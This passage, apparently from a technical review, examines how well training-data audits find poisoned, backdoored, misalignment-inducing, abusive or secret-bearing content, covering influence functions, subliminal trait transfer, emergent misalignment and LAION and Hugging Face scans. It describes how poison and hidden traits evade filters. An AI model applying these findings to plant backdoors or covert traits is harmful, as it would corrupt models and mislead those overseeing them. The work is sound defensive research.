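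Suppose both models recognise all 150 gibberish pages and neither recognises any of the 100 notes. The search finds the gibberish and leaves the notes in the pool. The oracle then finds no hits in a sample from the pool, however large the sample. If it labelled the whole pool, the audit would certify 100% recall when true recall is 60%. The two models would agree on every target item, but that agreement would be misleading, as is the overlap between two searches that miss the same items. The audit can't be corrected for the oracle's errors, because the oracle's sensitivity to the missed items is zero.

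Figalová and colleagues' data show a milder version of this problem. The first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 of the 316 qualifying studies, and the table shows how many of those a second reader would have caught.

| Second reader | Recall on all 316 | Caught of the 55 missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lead reviewer | 83% | 46 (84%) |
| Team of four assistants | 82% | 35 (64%) |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 34 (62%) |
| GPT-5.4 again | 83% | 15 (27%) |

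An auditor who used the second GPT-5.4 run to check the first and assumed a sensitivity of 83% would overestimate the sensitivity threefold. The comparison favors the lead reviewer, who also decided which studies qualified. Gemini 3 also has an advantage because it kept 63% of all the records.

Choosing a grading model from a different company doesn't necessarily make shared errors less likely. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models picked the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Models of the same family shared more errors than other models on one dataset and fewer on another. The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of small open-weight models was only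 0.07.

These correlations allow a rough correction. If the proxy and the oracle each miss 20% of target items and their errors have correlation ρ, they both miss a given target item with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a ρ of 0.07, the oracle recognises 74% of the items that the proxy missed, and the limit on missed items rises from 251 to 338. At 0.56, it recognises only 35%, and the limit rises to 714. An auditor shouldn't use either correlation, though, because they come from picking the better of two answers, which is a very different task from spotting poison.

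Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

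The auditor can measure how often the oracle misses the same items as the search by running the search on newly written target items of many kinds and giving the oracle only those that the search excluded. If the oracle recognises 30 out of 40, its sensitivity to items of that sort is at least 61% with 95% confidence, and the auditor should divide by that lower bound. If it recognises none, a sample without hits provides no evidence about such items, and the audit needs a different oracle.

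## Searching by effect on the trained model

When readers cannot recognise target items from their text, an auditor can search for them by their effect on the model. An item is *influential* for a behaviour if removing it from the training data and retraining the model would change that behaviour. Influence depends on the model as well as the text, so the same item can be a target for one model and not for another.

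### Influential examples and harmful ones

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most harmful examples are also the most influential. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second model classified 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to broader questions as misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, averaging over 12 random seeds.

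| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---:|
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in a mixture of the two, scoring 0.9998 out of 1, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. But the influence scores were at least as good for choosing which examples to remove.

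In the same experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad advice (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A filter with 95% recall could therefore leave the whole effect in place, at least when no other data dilutes the examples it misses.

This kind of redundancy also makes influence harder to define. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, removing any one of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 249, which would almost certainly still create the backdoor. Each document's own influence is then close to zero, so an audit that tests documents one at a time could find no target items in the corpus.

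### The influence formula

Retraining once for every document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the result with calculus. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation:

1. Let θ be the model's parameters, chosen to minimise the average loss L over N training examples. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example.
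2. Give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The parameters that minimise the loss shift slightly.
3. To a first approximation, the shift is −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which points in the direction that makes the prediction of z worse. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.
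4. Let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability of a certain answer, and ∇f its gradient. The change in f is ε times the influence of z:

   influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

5. Removing z corresponds to an ε of −1/N.

The minus sign turns ∇L(z) into the direction that improves the prediction of z. Multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges the shift in directions where the average loss is flat. The product with ∇f gives that shift's effect on the behaviour. Suppose a model has one parameter, the curvature is 4, and raising the parameter by one unit would lower the loss on z by 2 and raise f by 3. The influence is then 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and removing z changes f by −1.5/N.

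The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is false for large language models. Researchers therefore replace H with a similar matrix that is always invertible. The formula then estimates how the finished model would change if it fitted z slightly better while staying close to its current outputs and parameters. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this quantity rather than against retraining.

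Retraining a model once without an item does not reveal the item's true influence either. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers retrained a small network with one example left out at a time. The outputs varied so much between runs that removing one example looked almost the same as removing another. Slight differences appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs. An item's true influence is therefore an average over possible training runs.

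The standard method scores a group of examples by adding up their individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that this sum cannot capture interactions between examples. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, for instance, clean examples strengthened poisoned ones.

### What an exact search costs

Computing a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once. Scoring an entire corpus therefore takes about as much computation as pretraining, and the simplest method repeats this for every behaviour. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues estimated the cost at millions of dollars per query. The Hessian is also an obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and stores its curvature in a compact form.

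A newer method, MAGIC, works backward through the entire training run to compute how each example's weight affected one model prediction. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it estimates the effect of changing the data almost perfectly, but needs a separate pass through the run for each model prediction. That may suit an auditor investigating one known behaviour in a small model, but searching for many possible behaviours would multiply the computation.

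### What a text filter loses

To reduce computation, Grosse and colleagues tried computing influence only for the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warned that this "significantly biases the results". The filter excludes sequences that share few words with the query, however influential they are.

The loss probably grows with the size of the model. One of the queries was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in a desert. These shared the query's theme but few of its words.

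The team also searched without the filter. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so they compressed the query gradients, kept hundreds of them in memory and compared each document with all of them at once. They could still scan only part of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences, and said they had probably missed more influential ones. For rare items, such a scan is no better than a random sample, so scanning 10 million of the billion documents in the running example would reach 2.5 of the 250 target items on average, a recall of 1%.

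### TrackStar and compressed gradients

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored a whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, works as follows for a model with 8 billion parameters:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every passage.
2. Divide each component by its typical size, so that a few large components do not dominate.
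3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, and store it.
4. Correct for curvature, and reduce the weight of components that all queries of the same type have in common.
5. Scale every vector to length 1 and compare the query's vector with each passage's.

The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, and a billion documents would need about 240. Because TrackStar compares the query with every vector, it avoids the losses of an approximate nearest-neighbour index, but compression still reduces accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving at 65,536 numbers per vector, when the team reached its memory limit. *LoRIF* (2026) reduces storage by up to 20 times compared with an earlier method, but its largest test corpus had only 3.8 million examples.

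Chang and colleagues ran 5,415 factual queries and checked whether any of the top ten passages for each supported the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Search method | Queries with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| BM25 (word matching) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
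| Gecko (text vectors) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was much better at finding passages that move the model towards a fact, but worse at finding passages that state it. An auditor who judged TrackStar by reading its results would underrate it, because some of the passages it found gave only indirect support. For example, one passage said that a man was born in Amsterdam when the query asked for his native language.

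Neither column measures recall of influential passages. Training on the top ten passages shows that they matter, but lower-ranked ones might matter just as much.

### Two controlled tests

To measure recall, researchers have to know which documents taught the model something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made sure they knew by inventing facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 50 such facts, with 1 to 50 documents for each. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many appeared in the top N results.

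TRAK, a compressed-gradient method, had a recall of about 90% with one document per fact, but below 10% with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%, and every other gradient method stayed below 35%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the queries reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method exceeded 32%. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up names and rule words linked the queries to the right documents.

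This is bad news for a search for poison, since an attacker who plants 250 pages with one trigger is teaching the same thing 250 times. Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes:

- Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out.
- The usual training loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. At a p of 99%, only 1% of the signal remains.

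Removing that factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one difficult setting, recall for a simple comparison of gradients rose from 1% to 100%. However, the best number of tokens to average differed between tasks, and an auditor has no known answers to use in choosing it.

Removing the factor also helped on an existing set of real facts. The team deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. At the largest deletion, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

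In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact. They kept only the questions that the model trained with those sentences answered correctly and the model trained without them did not. They then checked whether influence scores ranked the relevant sentences highly in a sample of about 5 million.

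| What the model learned | Best share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---:|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

These figures measure precision. If 5,000 sentences contain a pattern, a top ten with 86% precision contains about 0.2% of them. The team also got better scores by comparing the influence on a correct sentence with that on a nearly identical wrong one. Without the wrong sentence, the method did much worse on reflexives and on words such as "anymore".

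For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that didn't mention both may be errors, since scaling every gradient to the same length, which TrackStar also does, seems to favour very short fragments. But many may be real influences, even if they look irrelevant to a reader. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the models must have learned much of what they knew from other text.

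### Items found and influence found

Influence is a matter of degree, unlike the presence of a trigger phrase, so an auditor has to choose a threshold before counting influential items, and recall depends on that threshold. The auditor can instead measure the share of total influence found, which is the sum of the influence scores of the documents found divided by the sum for the whole corpus.

The share of influential items a search finds can differ greatly from the share of total influence it finds. If a search finds 25 of 250 influential documents and those 25 account for half the influence, it has found 10% of the items and 50% of the influence. In a 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, so a search that found only these sequences would miss 48% to 88% of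 it. The Grosse percentages are rough because they leave out negative scores and include noise.

Documents that each fall below any sensible threshold can still have a large combined effect, which an audit that counts individual documents would miss. Suppose each of the 999 million excluded documents raises the log-probability of a harmful answer by one hundred-millionth. If the effects add up, the total increase is about 10, which makes the answer more than 20,000 times as likely.

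A few strong documents cause the opposite problem. If 11.9 million randomly chosen documents include none that score above the threshold, the auditor can certify that at most 249 documents above it remain. To bound their total influence, the auditor must also know how influential a single document can be. Grosse and colleagues rarely saw a score above 0.1, but even if no document could exceed that, 249 documents could add about 25 to the log-probability, which is enough in principle to raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to nearly one.

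### Villains on the web

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched web text for the source of the bad persona seen in emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became stronger after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. Strengthening one of these, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

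They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. They used an open web corpus because the models' own training data is not public. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and posts that had little in common except sarcasm.

For the crucial test, the team turned the top-ranked documents for three of the features into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned models on them. In one version, the answers kept the human-written text, with only the web page clutter removed. Models trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. In another version, GPT-4o-mini used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with under 10% incoherent. Model-written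 pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers under the same settings, so the villainous content mattered. The form of the pairs also mattered, but the experiment does not show whether the instruction format or some property of model-written text was responsible.

It also doesn't show that the villain stories created the persona during pretraining. Testing that directly would require pretraining a model with and without the stories, which was beyond the team's budget. An auditor who removed every villain story from a corpus could truthfully report 100% recall for them without knowing whether the removal had made the model any safer.

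### Traits that leave no visible sign

In emergent misalignment, a reader can see that the advice is bad, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a trait passing between models through data unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

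Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried ordinary sentences. The model GPT-4.1 nano served as both teacher and student:

1. The team collected 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, on subjects such as microscopes.
2. They told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and asked it for faithful paraphrases.
3. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the team discarded anything at or below 0.95 out of 1. They also discarded paraphrases with words related to the animal.
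4. They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.
5. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison student, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. The team then had the teachers paraphrase insults, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students' preferences still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

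These traits are harmless, and most of the evidence concerns a teacher and student built from the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the effect is an artefact of low-rank training, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes a model through small added matrices. Still, a reader given the dolphin paraphrases would have no reason to reject any of them. Deliberate attacks can be just as hard to spot. In the main tests in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), no data-level defence detected more than 6% of the poisoned samples.

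Influence scores do not need a visible sign, so they should help here. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested them on number sequences with three models and three animals per model. EK-FAC worked well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of sequences produced the full preference, and training only on the lowest-scoring ones pushed it below that of the original model. EK-FAC worked much less well for elephants on the same model. On OLMo-3-7B, no method reliably distinguished influential sequences from the rest for any animal except dogs.

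Scoring individual tokens and ignoring the worst ones in training was more reliable. The strongest signal usually came from *divergence tokens*, where teachers with other favourite animals would have written something different. An auditor needs those other teachers to find these tokens, so they must guess what kind of trait to look for. Gradient methods have a similar limitation because the auditor must supply examples of the behaviour to trace. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another, so a method's success on a known trait is only weak evidence that it will work on an unknown one.

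### Recall when nobody can label the item

An elusion sample is useless if the oracle can't recognise any of the missed items. The auditor can either define the target items by a property that someone can check, or measure the model's behaviour instead of counting items.

A developer who keeps records can check which model wrote a sentence about microscopes, even though nobody can see that model's love of dolphins in the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. If that model has an unwanted trait, the developer can remove everything it wrote. With complete records, a search for text written by that model has 100% recall, as an exact string search does. The removal will also discard many harmless examples, but another model can write replacements.

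Provenance records are rarely complete for web text, which may include unmarked output from any model. If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen documents and all of them have a verified source, then at most 1% of the corpus lacks one, with 95% confidence. In a corpus of a billion documents, up to ten million could still be of unknown origin. Provenance is therefore much more useful for fine-tuning data that a developer generated in-house.

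Retraining measures the behaviour directly. The auditor trains one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, and computes

share of effect removed = (rate with all data − rate after filtering) ÷ (rate with all data − rate before training).

In the experiment with career advice, removing the most influential fifth of the documents lowered misalignment from 45% to 40%. Misaligned answers were very rare before fine-tuning, so the removal eliminated about 11% of the effect of fine-tuning. This percentage takes the place of recall and can be calculated without labeling any documents.

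An auditor can get a guarantee by testing the retrained model on random questions. If it answers 299 of them without misbehaving, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on at most 1% of such questions. This guarantee covers only that model, because another training run on the same data might turn out differently. To show with the same confidence that at most 5% of runs would produce a bad model, the auditor would need 59 runs without one. That is practical for a small fine-tuning job but not for pretraining. The questions must also bring out the behaviour, which for a backdoor means including the trigger.

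Retraining can also help locate the cause. Leaving out one source at a time may show no change, because another source can teach the same behaviour. Training a separate copy of the model on each source alone avoids this problem, and the 295 examples of bad advice suggest that even a small source can produce a detectable effect. The copies should start from the same base model as the final system, since subliminal traits may not pass between different models. This test will miss a behaviour that appears only when a model trains on several sources together.

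## What searches of real training corpora found and missed

Researchers have searched real training corpora for images of child abuse, leaked passwords and text that teaches dangerous skills. The searches used lists of known items, text patterns and classifiers, because a person or a program can recognise such material. Neither could recognise the paraphrases that passed on a preference for dolphins.

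### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The law did not allow Thiel's team at Stanford to look for such images directly. The team instead sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel explained the method to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The service accepted five queries per second by default, so checking every link would have taken about 37 years. The team worked in stages:

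1. Select the links most likely to lead to abuse images, using keywords and the dataset's own estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe.
2. Send these to PhotoDNA.
3. Pass any hits to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could look at the images and reject false matches. A stray photo of a toaster would have spoiled the next step.
4. Take the vector of each confirmed image, find its nearest neighbours in the dataset and send those to PhotoDNA too.
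5. Run a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and pass the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
6. Compare the exact file hashes stored in the dataset with a US list of known abuse images.

The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is one suspected entry per 1.8 million links, roughly twice the prevalence in the running example.

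Neighbour search was very efficient. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset, where 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours. The 1,954 neighbours still online produced 88 more hits, including 43 distinct images. At five queries per second, neighbour search would produce a hit every four or five seconds. If the dataset contained no hits beyond the 3,226 entries, random checking at the same rate would have produced one about every four days.

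The count is a floor, for several reasons:

- About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, although developers may have downloaded the images earlier. If links to abuse images died at the same rate, the original number was about 43% higher. Thiel expected them to disappear faster than most.
- PhotoDNA and the hash list recognise only known images. New ones had to score high on Thorn's classifier.
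- The team started with the images that looked most suspicious. A known image could escape if it had a low score, was not close to a confirmed match and differed slightly from the file on the hash list.

Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found, which would put recall between 20% and 50%. A random sample could have tested part of that guess. Checking 5.4 million random links from the rest of the dataset would have taken about 12 days. If none had matched, the sample would have shown with 95% confidence that the search had missed at most 3,225 entries, which means a recall of at least 50%. But the sample would have covered only live links to images that PhotoDNA can match. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) warns about another image dataset that finding no hash matches gives no information about unknown abuse images.

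### What the cleaned dataset claims

LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset's image and link hashes with lists from Thiel, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---:|---:|
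| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, so the total was 2,236 distinct links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION removed them all without opening any.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to abuse images that the two organisations knew about in July 2024. Many of the links were probably dead, so the number of working links to known images may well be lower. But in parts of the announcement, LAION treats 2,236 as a limit on all suspected links in the original dataset, which the figures do not support.

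The two organisations' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. They missed at least 1,089, nearly half, which only Thiel's list caught. One likely reason is that an exact hash changes completely when someone resizes or resaves an image.

The overlap between the lists also suggests that more links remain. The organisations' lists, treated as one search, matched 1,147 links, and Thiel's search found 1,714, with about 625 in common. This gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of about 3,150 links in total, including about 900 that neither search found. The estimate is probably too low, because Thiel's team also relied on lists of known images.

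As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million samples that had suspicious keywords and an "unsafe" score above 0.95. A stricter version of the dataset uses a cut-off of 0.45 and leaves out 176 million samples. Removing so many harmless samples also helps because a list of only the 2,236 links would have shown people where to find the abuse images.

These cut-offs may remove some unknown abuse images, but nobody can tell what share. LAION chose 0.95 because it was the lowest score among the identified matches, although according to its log, 92 detected samples had lower scores. Thiel's team had also started with high-scoring images, so its finds make the cut-off look safer than it is.

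Re-LAION-5B is therefore free of links that matched these lists. This is useful and checkable, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall for abuse images.

### A full scan for working passwords

Searching for leaked passwords and access keys is easier in one respect, because a program can test whether they work. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The company Truffle Security scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 distinct working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The credentials included 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts and 349 GitHub tokens, 223 of which let the holder change code in the owner's repositories.

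The company tested the keys, so strings that only looked like keys were not counted. The scan read every file, so it had no sampling error and no losses from an index. It found no working tokens for npm or PyPI, two services that distribute software packages. For tokens in the format the scanner looks for, this is stronger evidence that the corpus contains none than an empty random sample would be.

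Recall still depends on the scanner's list of formats. The scanner would probably miss a password written in an ordinary sentence, a key split across two lines or a key in a screenshot. Auditors could measure some of these misses by planting test keys in different forms.

The set of files was also incomplete. After Hugging Face's chief technology officer added support for scanning storage buckets, another way of storing files, the company found what Ayrey calls "a vast quantity of new keys". Even a search with perfect recall on the files it reads will miss keys stored elsewhere.

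Counting distinct keys also doesn't show how many copies of each remain. Someone pasted a working Amazon key into a chatbot, the conversation became part of a public dataset, and other datasets copied it about 18 times. Finding one copy is enough to warn the owner, who can cancel the key, but an auditor who wants to keep a model from learning the key has to find every copy. An exact search can do this once the key is known.

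The set of working credentials also changes over time, so a later audit of the same files would have different target items. Of 6,802 MongoDB database logins, 6,121 still worked when the company checked them. The set of live abuse links in LAION-5B similarly shrank over time.

### A filter that never reads most documents

Developers can also filter a corpus to stop a model from learning a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and designed a filter with two stages:

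1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the other documents and removed those that scored above a cut-off.

The word list passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents without sending them to the classifier, so the classifier's recall applies to at most the remaining 8.42%. The filter keeps any dangerous document that avoids the listed terms, for example by using a foreign language or a euphemism.

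In pretraining both of the main filtered models, the team used only the word list and removed every document it flagged. They used the classifier for only one of the models, in a shorter final stage of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Skipping the classifier avoids its misses and removes more harmless biology, but the word list still misses the same documents.

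The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each answer separately, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

This is good evidence that the missed documents taught the models little of what the test covers, but it does not show how many documents the filter missed. The word list came from documents collected by the makers of the test, WMDP-Bio, so a dangerous topic absent from both those documents and the test would not affect the scores.

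The test also needed fixing, because choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Such shortcuts can make a model look more or less ignorant than it is, so anyone who measures a filter by the model's behaviour has to rule them out first.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Even a filter with perfect recall would not protect against a user who can find the dangerous text and paste it into the prompt.

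### How much a missed document matters

Researchers have measured the effect of imperfect filters by using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a classifier to find medical documents in a corpus of educational web pages. The table shows three possible cut-offs for the classifier. The last column is calculated for a corpus of a billion documents, 90 million of them medical, which is roughly the share the figures imply if all documents are of similar length.

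| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Medical documents left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 5% of the corpus's tokens | 94% | 51% | 44 million |
| Highest F1 | about 72% | 85% | 13.5 million |
| Top 20% of the corpus's tokens | 45% | 99% | 0.9 million |

F1 weighs precision and recall equally, so the cut-off with the highest F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. The team chose to remove the top 20% instead, although more than half of the removed documents were not medical. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which a filtered model quickly improved at the unwanted subject when even a few documents passed the filter.

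The 99% recall is an estimate from a test set labelled by a language model. On 300 documents hand-labelled by the researchers, that model had an F1 of 0.89, so some of its labels were wrong. Even with perfect labels, the estimate would be uncertain because the test set is a sample. If it contained 500 medical documents and the filter missed five, the 95% lower limit on recall would be 97.9%.

Filtering at 99% recall still left the models easy to retrain by one measure. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. That is about 0.0005% of the text used to pretrain it.

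This is compatible with the resistance to 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Predicting the text of medical papers depends partly on style and vocabulary, while the biology test measured factual knowledge. In DETER, too, smaller filtered models that had caught up at predicting medical papers still answered medical questions about as badly as before. To find out how much the missed documents matter, an auditor therefore has to decide which ability to measure.

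After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi then added one that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents with the highest medical scores. With this addition, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The effect extended to medical text that these steps didn't use, so the method may offset some of the filter's misses. But if the classifier overlooks a whole branch of medicine, the model still learns from that branch, and the added steps include none of its documents.

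*DETER* does not test how the results change as the number of missed documents grows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) varied the error rate by randomly flipping some of a good classifier's labels. When the error rate was low, a small increase made the filter much less effective, while further increases did less additional damage. The flips added false alarms as well as misses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misses. Still, it suggests that a drop in recall from 99% to 95% may reduce protection more than a drop from 60% to 56%.

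The unit of the search matters as well. A document about farming can contain a sentence about treating an infection, and a filter that judges whole documents will usually keep it. Rathi and Radford compared such a filter with one that removes individual medical tokens. They measured how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text:

- With document filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.
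- With token filtering, it was as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth.

The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on its test set, so misclassified documents probably explain only part of this difference. In another example, the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. A certificate that a filter removed 99% of French documents would not have covered those quotations.

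A poor classifier can still be a useful filter if the developer sets the cut-off low enough to remove nearly everything suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that large models could learn most other subjects from what remained, although performance fell in every area. They also warn that more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case the recall that is acceptable today would be too low.

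Image models give a similar result. Some people have proposed removing all pictures of children from training data, so that a model cannot combine them with sexual content. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) summarises a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu that tested more than 20 ways of detecting such pictures. The methods found about 94%. If one image in 20 shows a child, filtering a dataset of a billion images would still leave about three million pictures of children in it.

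Cretu's team trained image models with and without filtering out pictures of children, then asked them for a harmless stand-in, children wearing glasses. Users of the filtered models needed at most about ten more attempts to get such a picture. Filtering also made women in pictures of a "mother" look noticeably older, because it had removed many parents along with their children.

High recall can be enough to stop a poisoning attack. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work. A filter with 99% recall would leave two or three of them, far too few for that attack. The same recall would leave 900,000 of 90 million medical documents, and a model may learn a lot from those. An auditor filtering out knowledge can therefore leave a very large number of documents even at high recall, and there is no known threshold below which the rest are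 harmless.

Recall is much easier to certify when target items are common. If 9% of documents are medical, a random sample of about 660 documents should contain 59 medical ones, and a filter must catch all 59 to certify 95% recall. The running example needs a sample of about 236 million. Certifying 99% recall for the medical filter takes about 3,300 random documents, if the filter catches all 299 medical ones in the sample. A filter with a true recall of 99% would probably miss about three of them, and the sample would then certify a recall of about 97.4%.

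Text containing dangerous knowledge is rarer than medical text, so the effort needed for a real filter would fall somewhere in between. The labels would also have to come from experts who agree on what counts as dangerous.

### What developers disclose

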